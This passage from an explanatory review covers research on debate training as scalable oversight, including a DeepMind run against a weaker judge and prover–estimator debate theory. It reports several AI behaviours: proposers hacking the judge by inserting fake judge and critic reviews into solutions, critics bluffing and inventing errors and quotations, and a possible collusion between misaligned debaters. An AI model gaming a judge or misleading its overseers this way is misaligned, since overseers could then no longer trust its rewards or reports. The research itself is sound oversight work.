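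In each training step, the model debated 64 problems eight times each. The trainers compared each proposer's reward with the average for the eight proposers on the same problem, and did the same for the critics. A run of 100 steps with four-turn debates produced more than 50,000 debates and cost about $250, or half a cent per debate. The New York University team
 had taken about half a year to collect less than 1/300 as many debates from people.

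### Better answers and worse verdicts

With the Llama judge, answer accuracy on new problems rose in all four set-ups, and both kinds of debate scored between consultancy and RLVR, as expected. With the Qwen judge, the four curves were hard to tell apart. That judge could recognise correct proposals almost perfectly from the start, so its verdicts were nearly as good a reward as the answer key.

But the verdicts became less accurate as the answers improved. In the four-turn run with the Llama judge, judge accuracy fell sharply after the first 50 steps, mostly because the judge rejected more and more correct proposals. The researchers read the transcripts and found that the critic had learned to condemn every proposal in strong language. For instance, it would complain that a solution was not a complete proof, which has no bearing on whether the final answer is right. The Qwen judge also began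 to reject more correct proposals, though more slowly.

The critic's payoff explains most of this, because it rewards every rejection, including a mistaken one. Suppose 80% of proposals are correct. A critic that exposes every wrong proposal and confirms every correct one wins 20% of its debates. If it attacks every proposal, and the judge accepts half of its attacks on correct ones, it wins 60%. The incentive to attack correct proposals grows as the proposer improves, because when 95% of proposals are correct, an honest critic wins only 5% of its debates.

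The order of the turns makes bluffing easier. In the two-turn game, the proposer cannot answer the critique. In the four-turn game, it can answer the first critique, but the critic learned to say first that the proposal looked correct, which left the proposer with nothing to rebut. The critic then called the proposal incorrect in its last turn, when nobody could reply.

### Why the proposer still improved

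A judge that is wrong most of the time can still give the proposer some training signal if it accepts correct proposals at a higher rate than incorrect ones. The figures below are invented and again assume that 80% of proposals are correct.

| | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct proposals accepted | 90% | 30% |
| Wrong proposals accepted | 30% | 5% |
| Advantage of being correct | 60 points | 25 points |
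| Verdicts that are right | 86% | 43% |

Late in training, this judge is right less than half the time, but a correct proposal is still six times as likely to win as a wrong one. The update compares each proposal only with other attempts at the same problem, so the fall in nearly all rewards makes no difference to the proposer.

This can't go on indefinitely. If the critic became so persuasive that the judge accepted only 2% of proposals, all eight attempts at a problem would fail about 85% of the time, and the model would learn nothing from those attempts.

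Wells and colleagues suggest that bad verdicts may be acceptable if a trainer cares only about the proposals, since the finished model would answer questions without a debate. That is reasonable for this run, where an answer key showed that the proposals were improving. Without an answer key, a trainer would see only that the judge was rejecting more proposals, which could equally mean that the critic had become better at finding real errors.

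The run's other products would also be poor. In the invented example, anyone who used the late verdicts as answer labels would mark 70% of the correct answers as wrong. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras had hoped to keep the opponent after training to check the model's answers, but this critic would be no use for that.

### Repairs and reservations

Wells and colleagues suggest two fixes. One is to penalize the critic heavily if the proposer can show that a critique is spurious. The other is to have both sides write their final statements at the same time, so that neither has the last word.

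The second repair would stop the critic from agreeing first and attacking later, but the critic would still have an incentive to attack correct proposals. The penalty for spurious critiques changes the payoff more directly, but someone has to decide which critiques are spurious. If the same weak judge decides, the proposer has an incentive to call every critique spurious. The team was unsure whether such patches would lead to a robust game or whether subtler faults would keep appearing. Kenton and colleagues used a word limit to restrain their own critic.

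A simpler option is to leave the critic untrained, so that it can't learn to bluff. In its best-of-N experiments, Arcadia Alignment had found that a stronger critic made almost no difference to answer accuracy, even when results were averaged over three judge models. Wells and colleagues wanted to compare their trained critic with a fixed one but hadn't yet done so. But a proposer trained against a fixed critic for long enough may learn which errors the critic misses.

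The comparison with consultancy is weak evidence for debate. The team ran each set-up with only one random seed, although its other experiments gave similar results. It also spent more effort on improving the debate prompts than on the consultancy prompts. The debaters' instructions included a note about seeking the truth, and the team hadn't tested the effect of removing it.

Kenton and colleagues add that the starting model could already solve most of MATH and judge the solutions. They think Wells and colleagues therefore limited its reasoning to 768 tokens, artificially weakening it to make room for improvement. Some of the gain in answer accuracy could then come from the model learning to work within the limit.

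The evidence about the critic is stronger, because the same behaviour appeared with both judges and the payoff predicts it. Wells and colleagues distinguish choices that affect where training starts, such as the prompts and initial weights, from choices that affect where it leads, such as the order of turns and what the judge rewards. They attribute the bluffing to the second kind, so they expect it with other models and tasks.

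### Making a false alarm costly

*Prover–estimator debate* gives the second player a reason not to bluff. Its inventors designed it for a different problem, obfuscated arguments, which are false arguments whose flaw neither debater can find. Such arguments had stopped OpenAI's human debates. Prover–estimator debate was one reason Wells and colleagues became interested in games with unequal roles.

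Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, explain the idea in plain language. The prover, Alice, breaks a claim into smaller claims. The estimator, Bob, writes no critique and only says how likely each claim is to be true. Alice then has to show that one of his probabilities is wrong. The game goes like this:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability that the claim at issue is true.
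2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into smaller ones.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the smaller claims. Alice gains if these imply that his earlier probability was wrong in the direction she named, and loses if they imply the opposite.
4. Alice picks one of the smaller claims, and they repeat steps 2 and 3 with that claim.
5. When a claim is simple enough, the judge checks it, and Alice gains or loses according to how far Bob's probability was from the truth.

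*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* sets Alice's payoff in each round at:

*rᵏ a* (*v* − *p*)

Here *p* is Bob's probability for the current claim, and *a* is +1 if Alice calls *p* too low, −1 if she calls it too high and 0 if she accepts it. In the last round, *v* is the judge's verdict on the claim, either 1 or 0. In earlier rounds, the trainer uses Bob's probabilities to randomly set the smaller claims to true or false, and *v* is 1 if the larger claim follows from them and 0 if it doesn't. Because *r* is below 1 and *k* counts down to 0, later rounds carry more weight. Bob's payoff is always the negative of Alice's.

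Suppose Bob imitates Wells and colleagues' critic and assigns a correct claim a probability of only 10%. If the judge can check the claim directly, Alice says the probability is too low, the judge finds the claim true, and Bob loses 0.9. Bob writes no speeches, so he can't sway the judge with strong language. The judge still has to be right about the final claim, but no longer has to decide which of two debaters sounds more convincing.

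### A flaw that nobody can find

The payoffs are easiest to follow with only one layer of smaller claims and *r* set to ¼. In the earlier example, Alice falsely says that the product of two large primes is itself prime. Suppose she splits the possible divisors, up to the number's square root, into 100 ranges and says that none contains a divisor. Exactly one does, and Bob knows that she is wrong, but neither debater knows which range it is.

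Bob no longer has to guess the bad range. He gives "the number is prime" a probability of 0% and says that exactly one range contains a divisor, with every range equally likely. Under these probabilities, each of Alice's 100 smaller claims is 99% likely to be true.

These estimates agree with each other, so Alice gains nothing in the first round. She then picks a range, and for simplicity the judge can check it. If she says that 99% is too low, she gains 0.01 when the range has no divisor, which happens 99 times in 100, and loses 0.99 the other time:

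0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0

Saying that 99% is too high also gives her an average of zero. She could profit only by knowing which range contains the divisor.

Alice also receives an opening reward if Bob's first estimate agrees with her answer. With one layer, this reward is *r*², or 0.0625. If she had said the number isn't prime, Bob would have agreed and she would have earned the reward. She therefore does better by telling the truth, even though Bob never found the flaw in her false argument.

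Bob has to say how the claims depend on each other as well as how likely each one is. If he gave each of the 100 claims a 99% chance and treated them as independent, the chance that all were true would be about 37%, which contradicts his 0%. In general, he needs a probability for every combination of true and false claims, and ten claims have 1,024 combinations. The method is therefore efficient only when Alice makes a few claims per round or when Bob's uncertainty has a simple pattern, as it does here.

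### Honest arguments that fail

The same tactic lets a dishonest Bob defeat some honest arguments. Suppose the number really is prime, and Alice truthfully makes the same 100 claims. Bob can give the same estimates as before. Alice can gain only 0.01, by picking any range and saying 99% is too low. If Bob had agreed with her from the start, she would have received 0.0625, so he gains by lying.

He can't do this if the argument has slack. Suppose Alice says that most of 99 studies show that a drug works, and 66 of them do. To make her claim false, Bob has to suppose at least 17 of the 66 are wrong. His probabilities for those 66 studies can then average no more than about 74%. Alice picks the one he rated lowest, the judge confirms it, and Bob loses at least 0.26.

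| Alice's argument | Bob's estimates | Alice's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| False: 100 ranges, one with a hidden divisor | 0% for the claim, 99% for each range | 0 |
| True: 100 ranges, none with a divisor | The same | 0.01 |
| True: 66 of 99 studies agree | 0% for the claim, about 74% for each of the 66 | 0.26 |
| True: either argument | 100% for the claim and every true part | 0.0625 |

The theory measures this slack with a number, ρ. If Bob's error on each smaller claim is at most ε, the chance of getting the main conclusion wrong must be at most ρ times ε. The argument from studies has a ρ of about 4, while the argument from 100 ranges has a ρ of 100. The rules set *r* to 1/ρ, so a trainer could make the game work for the second argument, but the opening reward would shrink to 0.0001. More layers shrink it further. With a ρ of 4 and three layers, Alice's reward for honesty is 1/256,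 or about 0.004.

Without enough stability, the game should still give a liar no advantage, but it may reject a correct answer. In the discussion under Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes praised the mathematics but objected that the stability condition rules out proofs in which every step has to be correct. She didn't think the new rules solved the examples from her own work on obfuscated arguments. The game's inventors hadn't shown, or claimed to have shown, that most questions have stable arguments.

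Another commenter asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving answered that the two must have similar knowledge and ability, as copies of one model would. In the example, if Alice secretly knew the divisor, she could pick the range containing it, say that 99% is too high, and win 0.99.

### Whether training can find Bob's strategy

The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but doesn't give trainers a way to produce him. It builds his estimates step by step, each time correcting whatever would let Alice tell them apart from the truth. Each correction requires the right answers to the smaller claims, which trainers don't have. The 2026 revision of *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* acknowledges that nobody could run this procedure. It also corrects an error in the original definition of stability.

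The paper recommends updating Bob several times for every update to Alice. The proof assumes that Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then finds his best reply, an arrangement called a *Stackelberg game*. If Bob adapts too slowly, training may reward Alice for lies that would not have benefited her against a better Bob.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate training. The safety case requires stable arguments and judges without large systematic errors. It also requires evidence that the models haven't avoided trying strategies that would earn a high reward, and that training has come close to the best strategies for both sides. Buhl and colleagues are significantly uncertain whether ordinary training would reach those strategies in a realistic time. Their evidence comes from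 games small enough to write out as a table, and debate is too large for that.

### A prover that hardly changed

Guan and Hou (2026) tested this with language models in *When Debate Fails*, using QuALITY, the reading-comprehension dataset from earlier debate studies. The prover had to support a claim that a given answer was correct by splitting it into smaller claims about the story. Both debaters started as copies of Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, and then trained separately. Guan and Hou also tried versions with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. GPT-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0 judged the final claims by majority vote over several checks.

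The researchers updated the estimator after every batch of debates and the prover after every fifth. The prover earned reward for finding claims that the estimator had misjudged and for reaching correct answers. The researchers penalised the estimator by the *Brier score*, the squared difference between its probability and the truth, instead of using the payoff in the theory. An estimator that always answers 50% gets 0.25, and a perfect one gets 0. This score provided a more direct training signal than the theoretical payoff would have, but it relied on the stronger models to label the claims as true or false.

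Even so, the estimator didn't improve reliably: its accuracy stayed around 60%, and its Brier score fluctuated throughout training. The prover's average reward was mostly below zero. Its *KL divergence*, which measures how far a model's output probabilities have moved from those of the original model, stayed almost flat. Guan and Hou concluded that an untrained prover would probably have done about as well. The larger models showed no clear improvement either. Training the 8B version for 120 rounds took four days.

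A transcript from the 3B model shows how the debates went wrong. The prover's first smaller claim didn't represent the main claim, and the next had no direct connection to the first. The estimator gave probabilities near 50% at every level, even though it had the story in front of it. Guan and Hou list four assumptions of the theory that broke down:

| Assumption | What happened |
|---|---|
| The estimator's probabilities are well calibrated | The Brier score varied widely and didn't consistently improve |
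| The claim splits into parts that stably support it | The parts drifted away from the claim |
| Each side finds a near-best reply to the other | The prover barely changed, and its reward stayed near or below zero |
| The final check is reliable | Rewards were noisy and only weakly related to correctness |

These problems made one another worse. When a claim has little to do with the question, even a correct check of the claim provides little evidence about the answer. The estimator then learns from poor labels, and the prover gets little useful information from attacking the estimates.

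The theory assumes that an honest prover can tell whether its smaller claims are true. This assumption probably failed too, since a model with a billion parameters may not be able to do that for a 5,000-word story. If neither side can, the prover can't identify which of the estimator's probabilities are wrong, and its expected reward under the original payoff should be about zero. A reward near zero could therefore mean that the prover couldn't tell which claims were true, even if the payoff was sound.

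### What the failure says about the theory

Guan and Hou argue that the cause was a structural mismatch between the game's incentives and the way models learn, not merely a lack of scale. Their experiment can't establish this. They list small models, shallow debates and limited computing power among the likely reasons for the lack of learning. The 1B prover also had few chances to learn: with at most 100 rounds and one update every five rounds, it had no more than 20 updates, each with a penalty for moving away from the original model. Wells and colleagues' runs had around 100 updates, each based on 512 debates.

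Guan and Hou write in their abstract that the agents either exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into uninformative play. The results support only the second description, because the prover hardly changed and so can't have learned to exploit anything. The experiment included no arguments with deliberately hidden flaws, so it didn't test the problem that prover–estimator debate was meant to solve. Guan and Hou planned to compare the method with a model that answers directly and with a more conventional debate, but they report no answer accuracy for any of the three.

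Their proposed next steps would help separate the possible causes. They suggest starting with claims that a program can check, keeping only those clearly connected to the question, and training the estimator until its probabilities are reliable. They would train both sides together only after that, and turn to hidden flaws once joint training worked.

### A bad payoff and a strategy not learned

Wells and colleagues' critic learned to bluff because its payoff rewarded bluffing. A stronger critic or a longer run would probably bluff more, so the remedy is to change the rules. Guan and Hou's debaters learned too little for their payoff to matter much, and better models and cleaner labels might fix that without any change to the game.

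A trainer can look for the difference during a run. In the first case, the critic wins more often and its style changes, while spot checks against known answers show the judge's verdicts getting worse. In the second, the rewards stay noisy and the model changes little. A trainer who looked only at answer accuracy would have missed the first problem, because the proposals were improving.

Prover–estimator debate would remove the reward for false alarms that spoiled the first game, at least on questions with stable arguments. But it is much harder for the models, which have to split a claim into relevant parts and judge how the parts depend on one another. The reward for doing this honestly may also be very small. Nobody has yet trained a pair of models to play the game well enough to show whether the reward works.

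## Google DeepMind's 2026 training run against a weaker judge

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a training run in which a critic kept a model from learning most of the tricks that fooled its judge. The model solved mathematics problems and was rewarded based on a weaker model's verdicts. When the judge saw only the solutions, the model's answers improved for a while and then got worse, although its reward kept rising. When a critic attacked each solution before the judge ruled, accuracy rose slightly higher and stayed there.

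The team chose mathematics because the problems have known answers, so it could measure how often the judge was wrong. It is mainly interested in tasks that no program can mark, such as writing code that other people can maintain. In their post about the work, Kenton and colleagues predict that developers will use current models to reward the next generation, while people write the rules of the debate and audit the results. They worry that rewarding a model for cheating in training, such as by editing the tests its code has to pass, will teach it to cheat more generally.

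### Proposer, critic and judge

A Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning played both the proposer and the critic. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which the researchers kept frozen. On its own, the judge solved about 67% of the problems. The debater started slightly below that and soon overtook it, so for most of the run a weaker model was supervising a stronger one.

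The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. The researchers trained on half of them and tested on the other half. They used the answer key to measure results, and used it for training only in a separate RLVR run that served as a ceiling.

Both debaters could reason privately before writing. The judge read what they wrote and decided whether the proposer's final answer was correct. It was told to ignore persuasive language and warned that the critic would look for flaws even in a correct solution. The judge voted eight times on every transcript, and each debater's reward was its share of the votes, so six votes for the proposer gave the proposer 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

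Averaging the judge's eight votes makes the reward less noisy. If the votes on a solution are independent, their average has an eighth of the variance of a single vote. Averaging doesn't correct mistakes the judge makes every time, so a trick that fools it in all eight votes still gets the full reward.

The critic lost some of its reward if it went over a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. The proposer's solution had no such limit.

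### Choosing a turn to train

For each problem, the trainers pick one turn of the debate at random. The model writes the debate up to that turn once, then writes several versions of the turn. Each version gets its own ending and verdict. The trainers update the model only on the chosen turn.

If the critic is chosen, the model writes one solution and several critiques of it. With three critiques, for example, the judge might give the proposer 0.75, 0.50 and 0.25, and the critic would then receive 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75. All three critiques attack the same solution, so the differences in reward come from the critiques and from chance in the judge's votes. If the proposer is chosen, the model writes several solutions and one critique of each, so a solution that is easy to criticize tends to receive a lower reward.

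For long debates, branching at a single turn takes less compute than the full trees that Arnesen and colleagues used. But in a two-turn debate, about half of the training data trains the model to criticise rather than to solve problems.

### Measuring how well the judge judges

Because plain accuracy flatters a judge who accepts nearly everything, Kenton and colleagues used the *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC) to compare the judge's verdicts with the answer key:

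MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP is the number of correct solutions the judge accepts and FN the number it rejects. TN is the number of wrong solutions it rejects and FP the number it accepts. A perfect judge scores 1, one that guesses scores about 0, and one that is always wrong scores −1.

The figures below are invented, for 100 solutions of which 70 are correct.

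| | Before hacking | After hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions accepted | 60 of 70 | 69 of 70 |
| Wrong solutions accepted | 10 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Proposer's average reward | 0.70 | 0.96 |
| Judge accuracy | 80% | 72% |
| MCC | 0.52 | 0.20 |

The first MCC is (60 × 20 − 10 × 10) ÷ √(70 × 70 × 30 × 30), or 1,100 ÷ 2,100. Judge accuracy falls by eight points, while the MCC falls by more than half. The MCC would also fall if a critic persuaded the judge to reject correct solutions, so it can reveal hacking by either debater.

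The team defined reward hacking as a fall in MCC during training, which is a little too broad. As a proposer improves, its remaining mistakes may become subtler, and the judge could miss more of them without being exploited. In this experiment, the answers and transcripts help distinguish exploitation from subtler mistakes.

### The main result

Without a critic, the proposer's reward rose throughout training while the judge's MCC steadily fell. Answer accuracy on new problems rose and then declined. With a critic, the reward rose less, the MCC stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy plateaued.

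| Training | Runs | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 72.6% |
| Judge and critic | 4 | 74.7% |
| RLVR | 1 | 77.3% |

The critic's contribution at the peak was about two points. The answer key gained 4.7 points over the judge alone, so debate recovered this share of the gap:

(74.74 − 72.63) ÷ (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 ÷ 4.67 ≈ 45%

The share of the gap that debate recovered is quite uncertain. The 95% interval for debate goes down to 73.7%, and if that were the true figure and the other two figures stayed the same, debate would have recovered only 23% of the gap. The ceiling comes from a single run. The researchers also treated several attempts at one problem as independent, which, as they acknowledge, understates the uncertainty in their statistics.

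The lasting accuracy matters more than the extra two points, because the researchers had to use the answer key to find each run's peak. A trainer without one would see only the reward, which in the run without a critic kept rising as the answers got worse. They could easily stop too late and keep a model well past its peak accuracy.

The proposer changed more slowly in the run with a critic, which complicates the comparison. To keep two-player training stable, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter, and only half of each batch trained the proposer. This could by itself delay hacking. Kenton and colleagues report no run without a critic at the lower rate, which would have helped check this. The transcripts are better evidence that the critic mattered, because the proposer's crudest tricks were missing even late in the debates.

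### How the proposer fooled the judge

When the proposer faced the judge alone, it learned to write the judge's opinion into its own solution. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of solutions included remarks in the voice of the judge or a critic, and by 60%, nearly all did. The proposer also used authoritative language, took shortcuts and sometimes declared that a problem was flawed. Meanwhile, the judge went from writing 3,000 words about each solution to writing 500.

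In one problem, a boss puts letters 1 to 9, in that order, on top of a secretary's pile during the day. The secretary takes and types the top letter whenever there is time. By lunch, letter 8 has been typed. The task is to count the orders in which the secretary might type the remaining letters.

The proposer reasoned that any of letters 1 to 7 could still be in the pile, which gives 2⁷ = 128 combinations, and that letter 9 would come next. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it may arrive after some of the others are done. If letters 2 and 5 are left, the order could be 9-5-2, 5-9-2, 5-2-9 or just 5-2. If *k* of letters 1 to 7 are left, there are *k* + 2 possible orders instead of one, and the total over all 128 combinations is 704.

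After answering 128, the proposer added a series of imaginary reviews. In one, the critic, Bob, "can't find flaws". In another, the judge finds the logic clean. The proposer called it an "Easy win", and the real judge accepted the answer. The published instructions tell proposers to expect scrutiny from Bob, which is probably why the model invented his review when he wasn't there.

A real critic makes this trick much less useful, because the judge can compare the invented review with the real one. In debates, the proposer still took shortcuts and occasionally claimed that a problem was flawed, but it stopped impersonating the other participants.

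### What the critic learned

Some critiques were what the inventors of debate had hoped for. In one problem, two sums add up to 8 and the task is to minimize their product. The proposer answered about 15.86. The critic correctly replied, in under 100 words, that this would require one of the sums to take a value that no three positive numbers can produce. The true minimum is about 15.97. The judge checked the objection and rejected the answer.

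The critic also learned to quibble, for instance by objecting that a problem didn't specify whether its numbers were real or complex. These objections won a vote or two but rarely a majority. In another debate, the critic claimed that a correct solution to a logarithm problem contradicted itself, but the judge checked the algebra and rejected the claim.

Early in training the critic often conceded that a solution was correct, but by the end it rarely did. The reward had overridden its instructions, so the critic ended up behaving the same way whether it was told to confirm correct solutions or to make the strongest case against every solution.

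Kenton and colleagues aren't very troubled by a dishonest critic, because they plan to keep only the proposer's first answer after training. They accept that the critic may lie, and compare it to a highly motivated defence attorney who argues the case whatever the facts. The comparison is generous, because a lawyer can be punished for inventing evidence, while the critic risks only that the judge won't believe it. The researchers found many of its efforts silly, such as announcing in bold or capital letters that a solution contained a catastrophic flaw.

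### Why the word limit was necessary

When the critic won the preliminary debates by writing at length, the proposer's accuracy collapsed. The critic already has an advantage because it can tailor its attack to a finished solution, while the proposer has to write a solution that can withstand any attack. Without a length limit, that advantage was too large for this judge to correct.

All three word limits prevented the collapse, and the runs had similar peak accuracy. At 150 words the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated, but accuracy held steady. Kenton and colleagues believe that, with current models and rules, debate training leads to judge hacking by default unless the trainers restrict the players.

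The 150-word limit also prevents some honest critiques, but nobody has yet found a looser rule that works. A short paragraph is often enough to point out an impossible value in a competition problem, but explaining a subtle error in a long program might take pages. A proposer could learn to make mistakes that can't be explained in 150 words.

In Wells and colleagues' experiment, the critic learned to condemn every solution. Kenton and colleagues attribute their different result to harder problems, more capable models and full fine-tuning. On problems that the model could mostly solve already, Wells and colleagues' critic may have had few real errors to point out. But Google DeepMind's critic behaved much the same on hard problems until the team capped its length, so harder problems can't fully explain the difference. The word limit probably explains more of it.

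### A weaker judge and a chance to reply

The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting it to fewer than fifty words. It could hardly solve problems on its own, so it had to rely on the debaters. Without a critic, the proposer hacked this judge very quickly. Adding a critic slowed the hacking, and letting the proposer write a rebuttal slowed it further. Answer accuracy was also lowest without a critic and highest with both a critic and a rebuttal.

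Training with the weakened judge and a rebuttal produced a proposer nearly as accurate as training with the ordinary judge and no rebuttal. The weakened judge's MCC started lower but fell at a similar rate. The team suspects that how fast a judge deteriorates matters more than how good it is at the start, although a poor judge still slows learning.

One debate shows how the proposer's reply can help the judge. The proposer had correctly solved a pair of equations. The critic could not name an error but urged the judge to look very carefully at one derivative, which a weak judge might take as a sign of a mistake. The proposer replied that the derivative was standard and correct, and the judge accepted the solution.

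With the weakened judge, the critic routinely made up quotations or falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the question, and the proposer learned to write rebuttals in capitals that accused the critic in turn. The judge still focused more on the mathematics than it had without the rebuttals. In preliminary runs with the ordinary judge, adding a rebuttal didn't help, probably because the critic alone already kept the verdicts reliable.

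### Debaters told to mislead

In another experiment, the researchers told the proposer to solve the problem privately, plan a subtle error and hide it in a convincing but wrong answer. At first, it mostly complied, though not very skilfully. Some solutions jumped to a number that didn't follow from the working, and one included the remark "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer".

Training soon overrode the instruction, because a correct solution is usually easier to defend than a false one and so earned more reward. Accuracy started much lower than usual but recovered to about the same peak, with or without a critic. After that, as in the other runs, the proposer without a critic began to hack the judge, and the one with a critic held up better.

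With the weakened judge, the team also told the critic to always argue for the wrong verdict, defending wrong solutions and attacking correct ones. This critic invented errors throughout training, and the judge kept believing it. The verdicts were worse than in normal debates, but the proposer's peak accuracy was roughly the same.

This is a relatively mild test, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge, because the instruction to lie is in the prompt and the model can learn to disregard it. A model that had acquired a goal of its own in earlier training might behave differently, for example by answering correctly whenever it expected a check. In their post, Kenton and colleagues add that two models that were already misaligned could collude to fool the judge, in which case debate wouldn't give a reliable signal. They want to start debate training before a model has any such tendency.

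### Testing for cycles

A stable win rate doesn't rule out the cycling that Irving and colleagues worried about in 2018. The proposer keeps winning the same share of debates if it and the critic improve equally fast, but the share might also stay the same if they merely swap one set of tricks for another.

The researchers therefore saved the model at various points and made proposers debate critics from slightly earlier or later in training. If a later proposer does better against the same critic, the proposer has improved. By this test, proposers made progress until about 40% of the way through training, and critics until about 25%. After that, neither improved consistently, and accuracy on new problems also levelled off at around 40%.

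The results showed no clear cycling. But the opponents in these matches were only 5% of the run apart, so a slow cycle could have gone unnoticed. Matching the final proposer against critics from throughout the run would be a stronger test, because an earlier critic might use an attack that the final proposer can no longer answer.

### Whether the critic has to learn

To find out why the critic stopped improving so early, the researchers kept the proposer fixed and trained only the critic, this time with the answer key. In one version, the critic earned a reward for correctly saying whether a solution was right, and it learned this reasonably well. In the other, it earned a reward only when it persuaded the frozen judge of the correct verdict, and it improved slowly.

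So the model could learn to recognise many errors but had trouble convincing the judge of them. The judge may have been too noisy to learn from or too unlikely to change its initial verdict. This is a problem for debate as a training method because a critic that can't convince the judge of a real error has an incentive to bluff instead.

In preliminary runs, the team also used existing models as frozen critics, which didn't learn during training. The proposer did about as well as it had without any critic, or worse. Kenton and colleagues conclude that training the critic alongside the proposer is essential.

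Using best-of-N sampling, Arcadia Alignment had found nearly the opposite: strengthening the critic made almost no difference to the proposer's accuracy. The pattern was similar when it switched to 30 randomly chosen questions. If a fixed critic were enough, the whole batch could be used to train the proposer.

The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because best-of-N can't show a proposer gradually learning what a fixed critic overlooks. In Arcadia Alignment's programming debates with rebuttals, a stronger critic may have helped at the highest levels of pressure on the proposer, but the effect was too small to distinguish from noise.

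The evidence from the training runs is also thin. The researchers mention the frozen critics in one sentence, without figures, and a frozen critic could fail for reasons other than being frozen. It might be bad at finding errors, or it might never have learned what persuades this judge. A fairer test would train the critic against the judge before freezing it, perhaps a quarter of the way through the run, when the critics seem to have stopped improving. If accuracy then held for the rest of the run, the trainer could skip much of the self-play.

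### Other attempts to stop the hacking

The team looked for simpler remedies that don't need a second debater. One was to show the judge two solutions to the same problem and reward the one it preferred. The researchers hoped that seeing a correct solution would make a wrong one less convincing. Instead, the proposer hacked this judge faster, because the judge often preferred a solution for reasons other than correctness.

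The researchers also asked the proposer to write short, numbered steps, which should be easier to check one at a time. Accuracy peaked lower than before and then fell faster. They suspect that keeping to the format took effort away from the mathematics. Allowing draws in debates didn't help either, although they report this only briefly.

Another experiment suggests why hacking is so hard to prevent. The researchers repeated the training with only a fifth of the problems. With the answer key as the reward, the model did much better on the problems it had practised than on new ones, but the difference was smaller with the judge as the reward. A mathematical skill may apply to only a few kinds of problem, whereas a confident tone that sways the judge will work on any problem. A model might therefore learn a trick from a few problems where cheating works and then use it on all the others.

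### What the run leaves open

Competition problems are unusually favourable to a judge because they have one correct answer and a critic can often point to the line where a solution goes wrong. On a question of taste or values, a persuasive but poor argument may be much harder to tell from a good one. Kenton and colleagues propose testing debate on such tasks by training with a small judge and using a more powerful model, kept out of training, in place of the answer key. This would be informative only if the powerful model doesn't share the small one's weaknesses. Even in mathematics, the judge and the debaters came from the same family of models, whereas a person supervising a much more capable AI might make quite different mistakes.

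Marking only the final answer also had drawbacks. Like RLVR, it rewards a solution that reaches the right number by bad reasoning. It can also make the judge's job harder. In the debate about the two sums, the judge found a flaw in the derivation and concluded that the answer must be wrong. This conclusion was correct, but flawed working sometimes leads to a correct answer. To notice such cases, the judge would have to solve the problem itself, which debate is supposed to make unnecessary.

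Debate training also needed more steps to reach its peak. Learning to criticise may interfere with learning to solve problems when one model does both. Two separate models would avoid this but require twice the memory.

No other team appears to have published a replication. Carro and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that the run provided the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking compared with ordinary RLAIF, but they still regard exploitation of the judge as an open problem. They tested juries as a remedy, varying the number of judges, how different they were and how their votes were combined. A jury of different models might correct a weakness that eight votes from one model share. The obvious next experiment is to train debaters against such a jury, to see whether a critic learns what persuades most of its members.

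In November 2026, Lechner and colleagues concluded from their theoretical work that training pipelines with cooperating debaters are promising and neglected. Cooperation would remove the critic's reason to attack correct solutions, but also its reason to expose wrong ones. It would also bring back the risk of collusion that led Irving and colleagues to reject shared rewards in 2018.
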